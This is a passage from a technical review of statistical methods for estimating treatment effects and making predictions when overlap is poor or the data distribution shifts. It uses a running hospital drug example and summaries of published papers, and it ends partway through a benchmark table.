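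The four over-70s on A contribute to every estimate, and they count for more as β falls. Extrapolating magnifies that difference. The line in effect gives the over-70s 12% of the total weight and the quadratic gives them 18%, compared with their true share of 20%. The standard errors are 0.98 for the line, 1.14 for the quadratic and 1.22 for the ordinary estimate. So the line gains precision mostly by giving the over-70s too little weight.

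The method chooses the polynomial by setting a target variance, such as five sixths of the inverse-propensity estimator's (equivalent to having 20% more patients), and using the highest degree that meets it. The paper tested this in 2,000 simulated datasets with limited overlap, varying effects and a true average effect of 0.75. Each cell gives the root mean squared error, followed by how often the 95% interval contained the true average effect.

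| Method | 500 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity weights | 1.18, 51% | 0.81, 65% |
| Trimming | 0.50, 63% | 0.44, 13% |
| Overlap weights | 0.43, 65% | 0.38, 11% |
| Polynomial extrapolation | 0.58, 94% | 0.44, 92% |
| Doubly robust estimator | 0.48, 80% | 0.30, 88% |
| Doubly robust with extrapolation | 0.38, 84% | 0.24, 91% |

With overlap weights, more data made the intervals less likely to contain the full-population effect, because the intervals narrowed around a different number. Overlap weights still had a smaller error than simple polynomial extrapolation at both sample sizes, though the doubly robust version of the extrapolation had the smallest error. An analyst who only wants a point estimate close to the full-population effect might reasonably prefer overlap weights to simple polynomial extrapolation, but the interval would be misleading.

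The paper also applied the method to the effect of smoking on young people's lung function, measured as the volume of air they could force out. The analysis excluded children under 9 because none of them smoked, so even this method began by restricting the population. Of the remaining 439 people, 65 smoked. The selected straight line gave an effect of −0.08, while polynomials of degree 2, 3 and 4 gave −0.13, −0.18 and −0.20. All the intervals included zero. With so few smokers, the estimate depends heavily on the degree of the polynomial, and the data can't show which degree is right.

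*Stable Probability Weighting* (Karapakula, 2023) models how the treatment effect varies with the features, using weights that stay moderate when propensities are extreme. An analyst can then average the modelled effects over everyone, but the estimates in regions with little overlap depend largely on the model.

### A threshold that falls as data accumulate

Dorn (2025), in *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, a paper on the programme of the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, keeps every patient but limits how much each one can count. To estimate the average score on A, it averages

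μ(x) + t × (y − μ(x))/max(e(x), b)

where μ(x) is the predicted score on A, t is 1 for patients on A and 0 for others, and y is the observed score. This is the usual doubly robust formula, except that propensities below b count as b. Dorn's threshold b falls as the sample grows, so in the limit the method estimates the effect in the original population. Crump and colleagues' fixed range of 0.1 to 0.9 excludes the same kinds of patient however much data there are.

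The threshold must fall slowly enough to keep the estimate's distribution close to normal, and fast enough to make the bias negligible. Suitable thresholds exist if the outcome and the propensity change smoothly enough with the features for the models to learn them accurately. Poor overlap makes accurate learning harder. If propensities are spread evenly down to zero, a twice-differentiable outcome function is about as hard to learn as a much rougher function, with only a limit on its slope, would be under good overlap.

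When the analyst has no prior view of how accurate the two models are, Dorn suggests the b that solves

b × (share of patients with e(x) ≤ b)/√M + b²√M = 1/√n

where M is the average of t/max(e(x), b)² over all n patients. At the first hospital, this gives a threshold of about 0.07. The correction term then counts each man on A about 14 times instead of 100, and on average removes only 14% of any error in the model's predictions for men. If the model predicted men's scores on A 5 points too high, the estimated average over all patients would stay about 2.1 points too high. The method preserves the original population, but for men it relies mostly on a model trained on five of them.

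Dorn's simulations used one feature and a distribution of propensities for which ordinary weighted estimators have no finite variance. Tests at the 5% level rejected the true value 8.8% of the time with 1,000 observations and 5.3% with 100,000. Clipping the propensities without an outcome model gave rates of 12.0% and 12.8%, so more data did not bring the rate closer to 5%.

Dorn also analysed 5,735 seriously ill patients, some of whom had a right heart catheterization, in which doctors pass a tube into the heart to monitor it. Trimming to 0.1–0.9 excluded about 18% of the patients and gave an estimated 5.8-point reduction in 30-day survival from the procedure. The new method kept all the patients and gave an estimated 6.1-point reduction, with an interval only 5% wider.

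This result suggests that little is lost by keeping the original population, but it is a weak test of whether the method recovers the right answer. In the polynomial paper's analysis of the same patients, inverse-propensity weights, overlap weights, trimming and extrapolation all give an increase in deaths of between 5.3 and 5.9 points. The effect apparently varies little with overlap, so changing the population hardly matters for these patients. When it might matter and the outcome model isn't trustworthy where overlap is poor, Ma and colleagues suggest calculating how large the bias from trimming could be.

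## Bounding the error of extrapolation with smoothness assumptions

To work out how wrong an extrapolation could be, an analyst has to limit how much outcomes can change between people with data and people without. A common limit is the Lipschitz assumption, under which the expected outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance between two people's features. If μ_A(x) is the expected score on drug A of patients with features x, then

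|μ_A(x) − μ_A(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

and the same holds for drug B.

Suppose nobody over 70 took A, and 20% of patients are 80 years old. To keep noise out of the example, suppose also that the hospital knows the average score exactly wherever it has data. If it uses the score on A at age 70 for the 80-year-olds, it gets an effect of 6 points for them, the same as for everyone else. But their true average on A could be up to 10L higher or lower. They make up a fifth of the patients, so the average effect is

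6 ± 0.2 × 10L = 6 ± 2L

If L is 0.5 points per year, the average effect is between 5 and 7. If L is 3, the average effect is between 0 and 12, so the hospital cannot be sure that A helps on average. An average of zero would require A to lower the 80-year-olds' scores by 24 points while raising everyone else's by 6. A doctor who has no opinion about L may well be able to judge whether that is plausible.

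More data on patients under 70 wouldn't narrow the range, but knowing that scores on A never rise with age, for example, would put the average effect between 6 − 2L and 6.

With several features, the analyst also has to define distance, for instance by deciding how many years of age count as much as a given loss of kidney function. That decision sets how much each feature can affect the outcome. For a yes-or-no feature like sex, the assumption simply caps the difference in outcome between men and women.

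### Intervals that allow for bias

With noisy data, the nearest patients aren't always the best guide, because there may be very few of them. *Finite-Sample Optimal Estimation and Inference on Average Treatment Effects Under Unconfoundedness* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2017) uses a method David Donoho published in 1994 to find the weighted average of observed outcomes that best balances worst-case bias against variance. It then widens the average's confidence interval to allow for the bias.

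Suppose 96 patients aged 60 and 4 aged 70 took A, scores at each age have a variance of 100, and we want the average score on A at age 80. Let w be the weight on the 70-year-olds' average and 1 − w the weight on the 60-year-olds'. The 70-year-olds are 10 years away and the 60-year-olds 20, so

worst-case bias = L × (10w + 20(1 − w))

variance = 100 × (w²/4 + (1 − w)²/96)

With L = 0.2, the results are as follows.

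| Weight on the 70-year-olds | Worst-case bias | Standard deviation | Worst-case root mean squared error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 | ± 5.7 |
| 0.09 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 4.0 | ± 5.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 3.8 | ± 6.1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 | ± 10.5 |

A weight of 0.3 gives the smallest error, but a weight of 0.09 gives the shortest interval, so the best estimator depends on whether the analyst wants a small error or a short interval. If L were 0.5, using the 70-year-olds alone would give the smallest error, despite the noise.

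The intervals in the last column are wider than usual. At a weight of 0.3, the ordinary interval of 1.96 standard deviations either way would be ± 3.3, and in the worst case it would contain the truth only 47% of the time. Armstrong and Kolesár replace 1.96 with a multiplier that depends on b, the worst-case bias divided by the standard deviation. The multiplier is the value that |Z + b| stays below 95% of the time, where Z is a standard normal variable. When b is above about 1.5, the interval extends by roughly

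worst-case bias + 1.645 standard deviations

on each side. The familiar 1.96 would be too cautious here because the bias can't be at its highest and its lowest at once.

For an average treatment effect with many features, a computer finds the weights by minimising the worst-case bias for each permitted level of variance. The analyst then picks the level that gives the shortest interval or the smallest error. The exact results assume normal noise with a known variance, but feasible versions of the intervals are valid in large samples without that assumption. Considering estimators other than weighted averages would bring little improvement, since it could reduce the worst-case root mean squared error by at most 10.6%.

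The choice of L determines how much the estimator uses the features. As L approaches zero, the best estimator becomes the raw difference between the two drug groups' averages, which ignores the features. When L is large enough, the best estimator compares each patient with the most similar patient on the other drug.

The same procedure works whether a kind of patient is rare or absent. If no patient of that kind took A, the interval eventually stops shrinking as data accumulate, and it then covers the range of effects consistent with the data and the assumption.

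### Why these intervals can be too wide

The interval's width depends on the worst case, even if scores actually change much less. If scores on A don't change with age at all, the interval for the 80-year-olds is as wide as it would be if scores fell by L points with each year of age.

The analyst has to choose L in advance, because Armstrong and Kolesár prove that estimating it from the data can't make a valid interval much shorter. The true relation could be flat wherever there are data and steep elsewhere, so an interval shortened because the outcomes look smooth will sometimes miss the truth too often. Armstrong and Kolesár also calculate how much shorter any valid interval could be on average when the features don't affect outcomes at all. In their application to a job-training programme, the reduction is less than 3%. They recommend reporting results for several values of L.

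Ma and colleagues instead object that the method applies worst-case reasoning to everyone, including patients with plenty of comparisons. When L is large, it also relies mainly on the nearest patients.

### Worst-case bounds only where overlap is poor

Ma and colleagues split the average effect into two parts. The analyst chooses a propensity threshold, as for trimming, then uses an ordinary doubly robust interval for patients inside it and Armstrong and Kolesár's method for those outside. The second interval is for the patients trimming would exclude, so it bounds the bias from trimming.

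In the noise-free example, patients up to 70 contribute 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points to the average effect, and the 80-year-olds contribute 1.2 ± 2L. The analyst raises L until the total could be zero, which again happens at L = 3, and then asks whether a slope that steep is plausible.

Ma and colleagues fit a model of the outcome where overlap is good and calculate its slope between pairs of people. For each person they take a high percentile of these slopes, such as the 80th or the 95th, and they use the largest value over all people and both treatments as the limit on how fast outcomes can change. If the finding still holds with the 95th percentile, overturning it would require outcomes to change unusually fast among the people without good comparisons.

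Their main simulation has 1,000 people and one feature between 0 and 1. L depends heavily on the percentile chosen, since the 80th gives about 5 and the 95th about 14. As overlap worsened, the trimmed interval contained the true average effect much less often. At L = 14, the worst-case interval reliably contained the part of the effect that trimming had dropped. However, the formula that generated the data has a slope of at least 20 near one end of the range, so the smoothness assumption was false. The worst-case intervals contained that part of the effect only because the outcomes didn't follow the worst possible path.

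The real-data test used a randomised trial in Pennsylvania that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. In a subsample of 539 people with 60 features, one treatment lowered the logarithm of unemployment duration by 0.2 relative to another. Ma and colleagues then selectively removed people to imitate an observational study. This left those with the most extreme estimated effects, about 8.5% at each end, with propensities between 0.005 and 0.03.

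Trimmed intervals missed the trial's result as overlap worsened. The 95th percentile of the slopes was only 0.32, mainly because people are far apart when there are 60 features. With L set to this value, the worst-case interval contained the missing part of the effect in all 100 runs at every level of overlap. It is therefore wider than a 95% interval needs to be, but combining it with the ordinary interval still gave a much shorter range than applying the worst case to everyone.

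The method can also show where new data would help most. In another simulation, overlap was poor in the middle of the feature's range and at both ends. The table compares places to collect more outcomes. It gives the width of the worst-case interval and, in the last column, how often the ordinary trimmed interval contained the true effect after the new outcomes were added.

| New outcomes from | Width, L = 4.28 | Width, L = 13.11 | Trimmed interval correct |
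|---|---|---|---|
| The middle | 0.096 | 0.128 | 5.1% |
| Both ends | 0.021 | 0.043 | 90.1% |
| A random half of people in all three regions | 0.012 | 0.018 | 98.5% |

Extrapolation is riskiest at the ends, because people there have well-studied neighbours on only one side, while people in the middle have them on both. Propensity scores alone would instead have slightly favoured the middle.

One weakness of the approach is that it relies on ordinary intervals wherever overlap is good, which Armstrong and Kolesár show isn't always safe. If there are more than two features and the analyst assumes only a Lipschitz limit on outcomes and nothing about how smoothly propensities vary, bias eventually outweighs noise even under good overlap.

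The comparison with observed slopes can also mislead. In the first hospital, women average 76 on A and 70 on B, and men average 60 on B. Suppose no man had taken A. If men and women differ by at most D points on A, the average effect lies within 11 ± D/2. The sexes differ by 10 points on B, and setting D to 10 gives an average effect between 6 and 16. The true effect is 2, because men average 58 on A, 18 points below women. Slopes observed elsewhere are a poor guide if doctors kept men off A because men respond to it unusually badly.

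### Limits on how much effects vary

Kwon and Sun (2025), in *Estimating Treatment Effects Under Bounded Heterogeneity*, limit how much treatment effects vary between kinds of patient, instead of how fast outcomes change. They assume the effects have a standard deviation of at most C.

In the noise-free example, this gives an average effect of 6 ± 0.5C, so the sign of the effect is uncertain once C reaches 12 points. The bound no longer depends on distance, so patients aged 71 could respond as differently as patients aged 80. If the 80-year-olds were 5% of patients instead of 20%, the Lipschitz range would shrink to a quarter of its width, but this range would shrink only to about 46% of its width. This is because a small group can respond very differently without adding much to the overall variance.

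Their estimator is a ridge regression that minimises

squared prediction error + λ × (variance of the estimated effects across patients)

Much like the Bayesian causal forest, this regression shrinks differences in the treatment's effect without weakening the adjustment for confounders. A very large λ gives the usual regression with one effect for all patients. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches that of a regression that lets the effect vary freely. If some kinds of patient took only one treatment, that limiting regression is restricted to patients with overlap. The method uses the λ that gives the shortest interval after allowing for the worst-case bias.

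Kwon and Sun based their simulations on data about military service and later earnings. Each cell shows how often the 95% interval contained the true average effect, followed by the interval's length relative to Kwon and Sun's.

| Setting | One effect for everybody | Effects vary freely | Kwon and Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, effects vary widely (C = 1,405) | 55%, 0.85 | 95%, 1.00 | 95%, 1 |
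| Overlap, effects vary little (C = 70) | 95%, 0.96 | 95%, 1.13 | 96%, 1 |
| Some groups without overlap (C = 1,452) | 82%, 0.36 | 88%, 0.38 (after trimming) | 100%, 1 |

With good overlap, the method's intervals are barely longer than the alternatives' when effects vary widely, and 12% shorter when they don't. Without overlap, its intervals are almost three times as long as the alternatives'. Most of that length allows for bias, which could be as large as 560, compared with a standard error of 160. The simulations gave the method the true value of C, which an analyst wouldn't know. Like L, C can't be learned from the data in a way that safely shortens the interval.

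Kwon and Sun therefore suggest raising C from zero until a finding disappears. They did this for a study which found that cash payments to poor mothers in the early twentieth century lengthened their children's lives. About 9% of the sample had no comparable families without payments. For families who received the money, the finding held only while the standard deviation of effects was below 0.5% of lifespan, or about four months, which seems a fairly low limit. For families who didn't receive it, the finding held at every value of C that Kwon and Sun tried, because all of those families had comparable recipients.

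In a second study, of hospital stays and patients' own medical spending, the estimated increase remained statistically significant even at C = $1,500.

### Limits on the outcomes alone

An analyst who makes no assumptions about smoothness or variation can use the outcome's limits, which are 0 and 100 for the health score. If the 80-year-olds average 50 on B, A could change their scores by anything from −50 to +50, so the average effect is between −5.2 and +14.8.

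Bounds that fill in every unobserved outcome in this way are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. They are very wide because they don't use one patient's outcome to learn about another. In *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations*, Lee and Weidner (2026) pool information within small groups of patients with the same features.

If neither of two such patients took A, the upper limit on their average score on A is 100. If one did, the limit is that patient's score, and if both did, it is the average of their scores. With a propensity of 0.5, the method uses 100 for a quarter of pairs, whereas Manski bounds use it for half of patients. With the men's propensity of 0.01, pairing only reduces the share assigned 100 from 99% to 98%.

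A guess at the propensity can tighten the bounds further. If the guess is g and the true propensity is e, the weight on the extreme value is

((g − e)/g)²

This is zero if the guess is correct, and about 6% if the guess is 0.4 and the truth is 0.5. If nobody like these patients ever takes A, this is 100% whatever the guess, so the bounds remain valid without overlap.

Lee and Weidner applied this to the heart catheter study from the previous section, estimating the effect on 30-day survival among patients who had the procedure. The Manski bounds were −66 and +31 percentage points. Sharing information in groups of up to three narrowed them to −7.7 and −3.9, with a 95% interval from −11.7 to −0.6.

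This impressive reduction still relies on smoothness assumptions. No two patients in the study had the same 72 features, so Lee and Weidner sorted similar patients into clusters of about ten and treated the patients within each cluster as identical. Their theory doesn't cover the resulting error. With clusters of about five, the estimated lower limit was above the upper one, which they take as a sign of possible bias.

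The method gives wider intervals when overlap is poor. In data from a randomised job-training trial, the 95% interval for the effect on employment ran from −1 to +18 percentage points. When people from a general survey replaced the trial's control group, it ran from −35 to +31.

### Choosing a treatment by its lower bound

A doctor needs to choose a treatment as well as know the range in which its expected outcome could lie. Pessimistic policy learning calculates a lower bound on each patient's expected outcome under each treatment, then picks the treatment with the highest lower bound.

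Suppose the five men on A at the first hospital average 58 and the 495 men on B average 60. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from each average gives lower bounds of 50.6 for A and 59.3 for B, so the rule picks B. It would switch to A only if the men on A averaged about 6.6 points more than the men on B. If no man had taken A, A's lower bound would have to come from an assumption, such as the limit D on the sex difference. That bound would be 76 − D, and the rule would pick A only if D were below 16.

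Shrinking the sex feature can lead to the opposite choice. Under the earlier prior, where sex differences have a standard deviation of 3 points, the model would use 32% of the observed difference on A, predict 70.2 for men on A, and recommend A over B. Shrinkage changes the prediction itself to avoid overstating how much men differ from women. Pessimism can leave the prediction unchanged and penalise the uncertainty around it, which discourages giving men a drug that few men have tried.

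Pessimism means choosing the treatment whose value has the highest lower bound. If the lower bounds hold, the chosen treatment's true value is at least its own lower bound, which is at least the best treatment's lower bound. The patient therefore loses at most the gap between the best treatment's true value and its lower bound. That gap is small if the best treatment is common in the data, however little is known about the others.

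If the best treatment is rare in the data, the guarantee is weak, and the rule tends to favour whatever doctors did before. The table shows how often each rule would pick the worse drug for men, given the hospital's patient numbers.

| True effect of A in men | Pick the higher average | Pick the higher lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 33% | 3% |
| +6 | 9% | 55% |

This bias toward past practice is sensible if doctors rarely gave A to men because they had seen it harm them, since men should then stay with B. If doctors were only following habit, the rule turns that habit into a recommendation. The bias can also perpetuate itself, because if men don't get A, there will be no new data to raise its lower bound.

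Under a different rule, minimax regret, the hospital chooses the treatment with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best choice. If no man had taken A and D were 18, men's average on A could be anywhere from 58 to 94. Men could lose up to 2 points if the hospital chose A and up to 34 if it chose B, so it would choose A under this rule but B under pessimism. With a true average of 58 on A, B is the better choice for men, but the hospital could find that out only by giving A to some of them.

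## Whether models become cautious outside their training data

The pessimistic rule leaves the prediction for men unchanged and subtracts a penalty for its uncertainty. A model can instead make the prediction itself more cautious by moving its probabilities toward 50:50 for patients unlike those in its training data. Few models are designed to do this, and the other models' predictions for such patients depend mostly on the form of the model.

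### A classifier that hedges where source data are thin

*Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) derives such a classifier from a game. A forecaster gives each patient in the target group a probability of each outcome. An adversary then picks the true probabilities that maximize the forecaster's log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The adversary's probabilities must reproduce certain averages in the source data, such as the overall recovery rate.

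The forecaster's best strategy is to give the least certain probabilities that still match those averages. A patient's uncertainty counts in proportion to the target density P_t(x), because the loss is an average over the target. The same patient counts toward the averages in proportion to the source density P_s(x). Setting the derivative for each probability p(y|x) to zero gives

−P_t(x)(log p(y|x) + 1) + P_s(x) θ·f(x, y) − μ(x) = 0

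Here f(x, y) lists the quantities whose averages must match, θ contains the multipliers that enforce the match, and μ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by P_t(x) and solving for p(y|x) gives

p(y|x) ∝ exp[(P_s(x)/P_t(x)) × θ·f(x, y)]

This is logistic regression with the evidence multiplied by source density divided by target density, the inverse of the density ratio. Suppose the evidence favours recovery by 2 on the log-odds scale.

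| Source density / target density | Log-odds after scaling | Predicted chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

Logistic regression with the same evidence would predict 88% in all three cases. For the hospital's men on A, the ratio is 1/34, or about 0.03, and the prediction is 51%.

The argument for hedging is that the outcomes of rare patients hardly affect the source averages. Men make up 2% of the hospital's patients on A. If their recovery rate were 50% instead of the observed 20%, the share of patients on A who are men and recovered would rise only from 0.4% to 1.0%. An analyst who lets the averages miss by 0.6 percentage points, to allow for sampling error, therefore lets the classifier make the cautious prediction of 50% for men. If that average must match exactly, the classifier has to predict 20%.

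The amount of caution depends on which averages the analyst chooses and how closely they must match. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) shows that with too few averages, the classifier makes its confident predictions where source data are common and target data are rare. In one example, replacing simple features with features of up to third order reduced the log loss on the target from 0.74 to 0.53.

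Liu and Ziebart tested the original robust classifier on four standard datasets, drawing 50 biased source samples from each. Always predicting 50:50 gives a log loss of 1 with base-2 logarithms. The robust classifier's loss was below 1 on all four datasets. Logistic regression, though heavily regularised, had a loss above 1 on three of them, with or without density-ratio weights. On the fourth, both versions of logistic regression beat the robust classifier because the relation they had learned from the source also held in the target.

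### When there are too many features

Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, acknowledge that with many features, their method's predictions can become almost uniform wherever source data are thin, which can be most of the target distribution.

Suppose a patient has 20 independent features, each with a source-to-target ratio of 0.8. None of them is unusual, but the combined ratio is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012. Multiplying evidence of 2 on the log-odds scale by this ratio gives a prediction of 50.6%.

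To fix this, they let the effects of chosen features generalise further than those of other features. The method multiplies the evidence from a chosen feature by the ratio for that feature alone. Suppose healthy kidneys add 1.5 to the log-odds of recovery, being male subtracts 1, and kidney function has the same distribution in both groups. The original method predicts a 50.4% chance of recovery for a man with healthy kidneys. If kidney function is a chosen feature, its ratio is 1, so the log-odds are 1.5 − 0.03 and the prediction is 81%.

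This assumes that kidney function matters in the same way for men and women. It also brings back some of the noise. To estimate the average for kidney function, the method reweights source patients to match the target's mix of the other features, so each of the five men on A counts 99 times as much as a woman.

The table gives the average log loss on the target. The last row is from a test in which a classifier learned from English and French versions of documents and had to sort German and French versions into six categories.

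| Data | Chosen features generalise | Original robust method | Logistic regression | Weighted logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| Vertebral | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Vehicle | 1.68 | 1.82 | 2.82 | 2.59 |
| Spam | 0.85 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| Documents | 1.88 | 2.44 | 11.04 | 10.39 |

Guessing uniformly among six categories gives a log loss of about 2.6, so on the documents the original method was barely better than guessing. Logistic regression was much worse than guessing because it was often confident and wrong.

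If every feature generalises fully, the method becomes logistic regression with density-ratio weights. The analyst therefore chooses how much to extrapolate rather than hedge, and can't tell from source outcomes which choice is right for the target.

*Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applies the same formula to image classifiers. A second network learns to tell source images from target images, and its output supplies the ratio in the formula. On three benchmarks, the resulting probabilities matched actual accuracy better than those from ordinary training. Because the two networks train together, the learned ratio is no longer a true density ratio.

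### What other models do by default

An ordinary model has no term for the ratio of densities, but it still has to predict something where it has no data.

In a Gaussian process, outcomes at similar feature values are correlated, and the correlation fades with distance. Far from the data, the prediction returns to the prior mean and its uncertainty to the prior standard deviation. Suppose the prior for the health score is 50 ± 20, and the hospital knows that the average score at age 70 is 80. The table shows the predictions for older patients when the correlation at distance d is exp(−d²/2ℓ²).

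| Age | ℓ = 10 years | ℓ = 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 80 ± 0 | 80 ± 0 |
| 80 | 68 ± 16 | 76 ± 9 |
| 90 | 54 ± 20 | 68 ± 16 |

This is a form of caution, but its strength depends on ℓ and on the shape of the correlation function (the kernel). Without data on patients over 70, the analyst can't check whether either is right for that age group.

Outside their training data, tree ensembles reuse the prediction from the edge of the data. If they also produce an interval, they reuse that too, so the interval is no wider at age 90 than at 70.

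Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units computes a function made of linear pieces, so its output follows a straight line beyond the outermost boundary between pieces. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) finds that this straight-line behavior begins almost as soon as an input leaves the range of the training data, and proves a version of this result for two-layer networks. Such networks can therefore extrapolate linear relations well but most curved ones badly.

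Linear growth makes a classifier overconfident. If the log-odds of recovery are 2 at age 70 and rise by 1 per decade, the predicted chance of recovery goes from 88% at 70 to 95% at 80 and 98% at 90, even if the classifier has no data on patients over 70. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes the general result that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from their data. It also reports a test of a network with GELU units, a smoother alternative. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but the network's predictions kept growing in both directions.

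### Drift toward the best constant prediction

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a different pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move toward a constant, usually close to the one that would minimise average training loss if the network had to ignore its input.

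For a classifier, the best constant prediction is the share of each class in the training data. At the hospital, the best constant prediction of recovery on A is 59%, which is also what a model that ignores sex would predict. A model that drifts toward this constant uses every feature less, not only the unevenly distributed one.

Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each set of inputs was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the model's predictions were to the constant. This trend appeared across eight datasets and three loss functions, in both convolutional networks and transformers. The unfamiliar inputs included noisy photographs, sketches of familiar objects, and skin images from patients in other countries.

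They trace the drift to the later layers, where the weights respond mainly to the few directions that representations of training data occupy. An unfamiliar input's representation lies partly outside these directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The network's fixed bias terms then determine most of the output, and in trained networks those terms alone came close to producing the best constant prediction.

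Predictions don't always drift toward the constant. Images altered on purpose to fool a digit classifier produced larger representations and moved its predictions away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted toward the constant when the photographs were blurred, but predicted higher ages when the photographs contained speckled noise. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network may have treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. They can't yet say in general when the drift will occur.

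Even when it does, the constant isn't always a cautious prediction. If 95% of the training patients recovered, the classifier would drift toward 95%.

Kang and colleagues show that the analyst can choose a training objective that makes a network's predictions drift toward a safer constant on unfamiliar inputs. In one task, a network earned 1 point for naming the right class out of ten, lost 4 for naming a wrong one, and got 0 for abstaining. Guessing a class without looking at the image earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points. On unfamiliar images, a network trained to predict these rewards drifts toward −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains. On four datasets, such networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar. Their advantage in points over standard classifiers, which almost never abstained, also grew.

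The drift seems to contradict the finding that ReLU networks follow straight lines, but the two results probably concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Take a small network that predicts

60 + 10 × max(0, x₁)

and has learned to ignore a second feature, x₂. If x₁ rises from 1 to 3, the prediction rises from 70 to 90, and it continues to rise for as long as x₁ does. If an input instead has a large x₂ and an x₁ near zero, the prediction is 60, however large x₂ is. Blurring a photograph probably resembles the second case, because it weakens the patterns the network responds to. An unusually high age is more like a large x₁. Kang and colleagues' theoretical results also assume that inputs have limited size, so they don't cover an input that grows without limit.

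For a hospital model with a few features such as age and kidney function, straight-line extrapolation is therefore the more relevant result.

### Intervals that become infinite

Weighted conformal prediction builds its caution into the width of an interval instead. The ordinary version, in its simplest form, has three steps.

1. Fit any model on part of the source data.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error for each patient in another part, the calibration set.
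3. Extend the interval on each side of the new prediction by the smallest amount that is at least as large as 95% of the errors. Count the new patient's unknown error as one of them, and treat it as infinite.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration patients, the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among all the errors. The interval therefore contains the true outcome at least 95% of the time, even if the model is bad. With fewer than 19 calibration patients, the new patient makes up more than 5% of all the patients and the interval is infinite.

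Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended this to a target group with a different mix of features. They weight each calibration error by the density ratio, so patients who are more common in the target group count more, and they also give the new patient a weight. According to *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026), a 95% interval is infinite exactly when the calibration patients hold less than 95% of the total weight.

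Suppose the hospital wants to predict how patients who took B would have done on A. It already has a model and uses all 255 patients on A for calibration. Each woman has a weight of 1 and each man a weight of 99, so the calibration weights add up to 745.

| New patient | Weight | Share of total weight | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 | 0.1% | Finite |
| Man | 99 | 11.7% | Infinite |

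The method in effect abstains for men, because the five who took A are too few for a finite 95% interval. In a hospital 2.6 times as large with the same proportions, 13 men would have taken A, and the interval for a new man would be finite.

The guarantee holds on average over the whole target group, not separately for each sex. When the new patient is a woman, each man on A still gets 13% of the weight. Her interval must therefore extend at least as far as the largest error among the five men, even if the model predicts women's outcomes very accurately.

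Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 90% intervals. Without a shift, ordinary intervals covered the true value 90.2% of the time. When the researchers changed the mix of features, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting by the true density ratio raised it to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between repetitions because weighting reduces the effective sample size.

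Analysts normally have to estimate the density ratio, and then the guarantee is no longer exact. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, limit the error in coverage by the remaining imbalance between the groups plus a term that shrinks as the effective sample size grows. At 95% confidence, that second term is about

6.2/√(effective sample size)

With the hospital's effective sample size of 11, the term is 1.9. Coverage can't be wrong by more than 1, so the limit is no use there. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take an effective sample size of about 15,500.

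The method caps the weights and leaves out the new patient's own weight, so it doesn't automatically produce infinite intervals. A selective version instead identifies the target cases that the source data can support and makes predictions only for those. On molecular data, the approach more than halved the gap between promised and actual coverage compared with existing methods.

*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) finds that the coverage error can follow a stable distribution when the squares of the estimated density ratios have an infinite average. The error of inverse-propensity weighting also follows a stable distribution when overlap is very weak.

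### A benchmark with three degrees of shift

In October 2026, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis) compared 12 ways of producing 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets. Each dataset has a variable for which engineers might use a model outside the range of its training data.

| Dataset | Source group | Target group under hard shift |
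|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | Up to 28 days old | Older |
| Heating load of buildings | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Power plant output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% |
| Yacht resistance | Lower speeds | Higher speeds |
| Naval turbine wear | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
| Remaining life of jet engines | One type of fault | That fault and a new one |
| Air quality sensor | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 |

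Under no shift, the source and target are random subsets of the same population, of unequal size. Under soft shift, the target leans toward one end of the variable but generally overlaps with the source. Under hard shift, the source and target don't overlap on that variable in the first five datasets. In the last two datasets, the features mostly overlap but their relation to the outcome can change, so this isn't covariate shift.

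Lawal and colleagues repeated each test five times and never used outcomes from the target for training or tuning. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true value, averaged over the datasets. Interval width is a percentage of the outcome's full range.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
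| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 29% |
| Network with random dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
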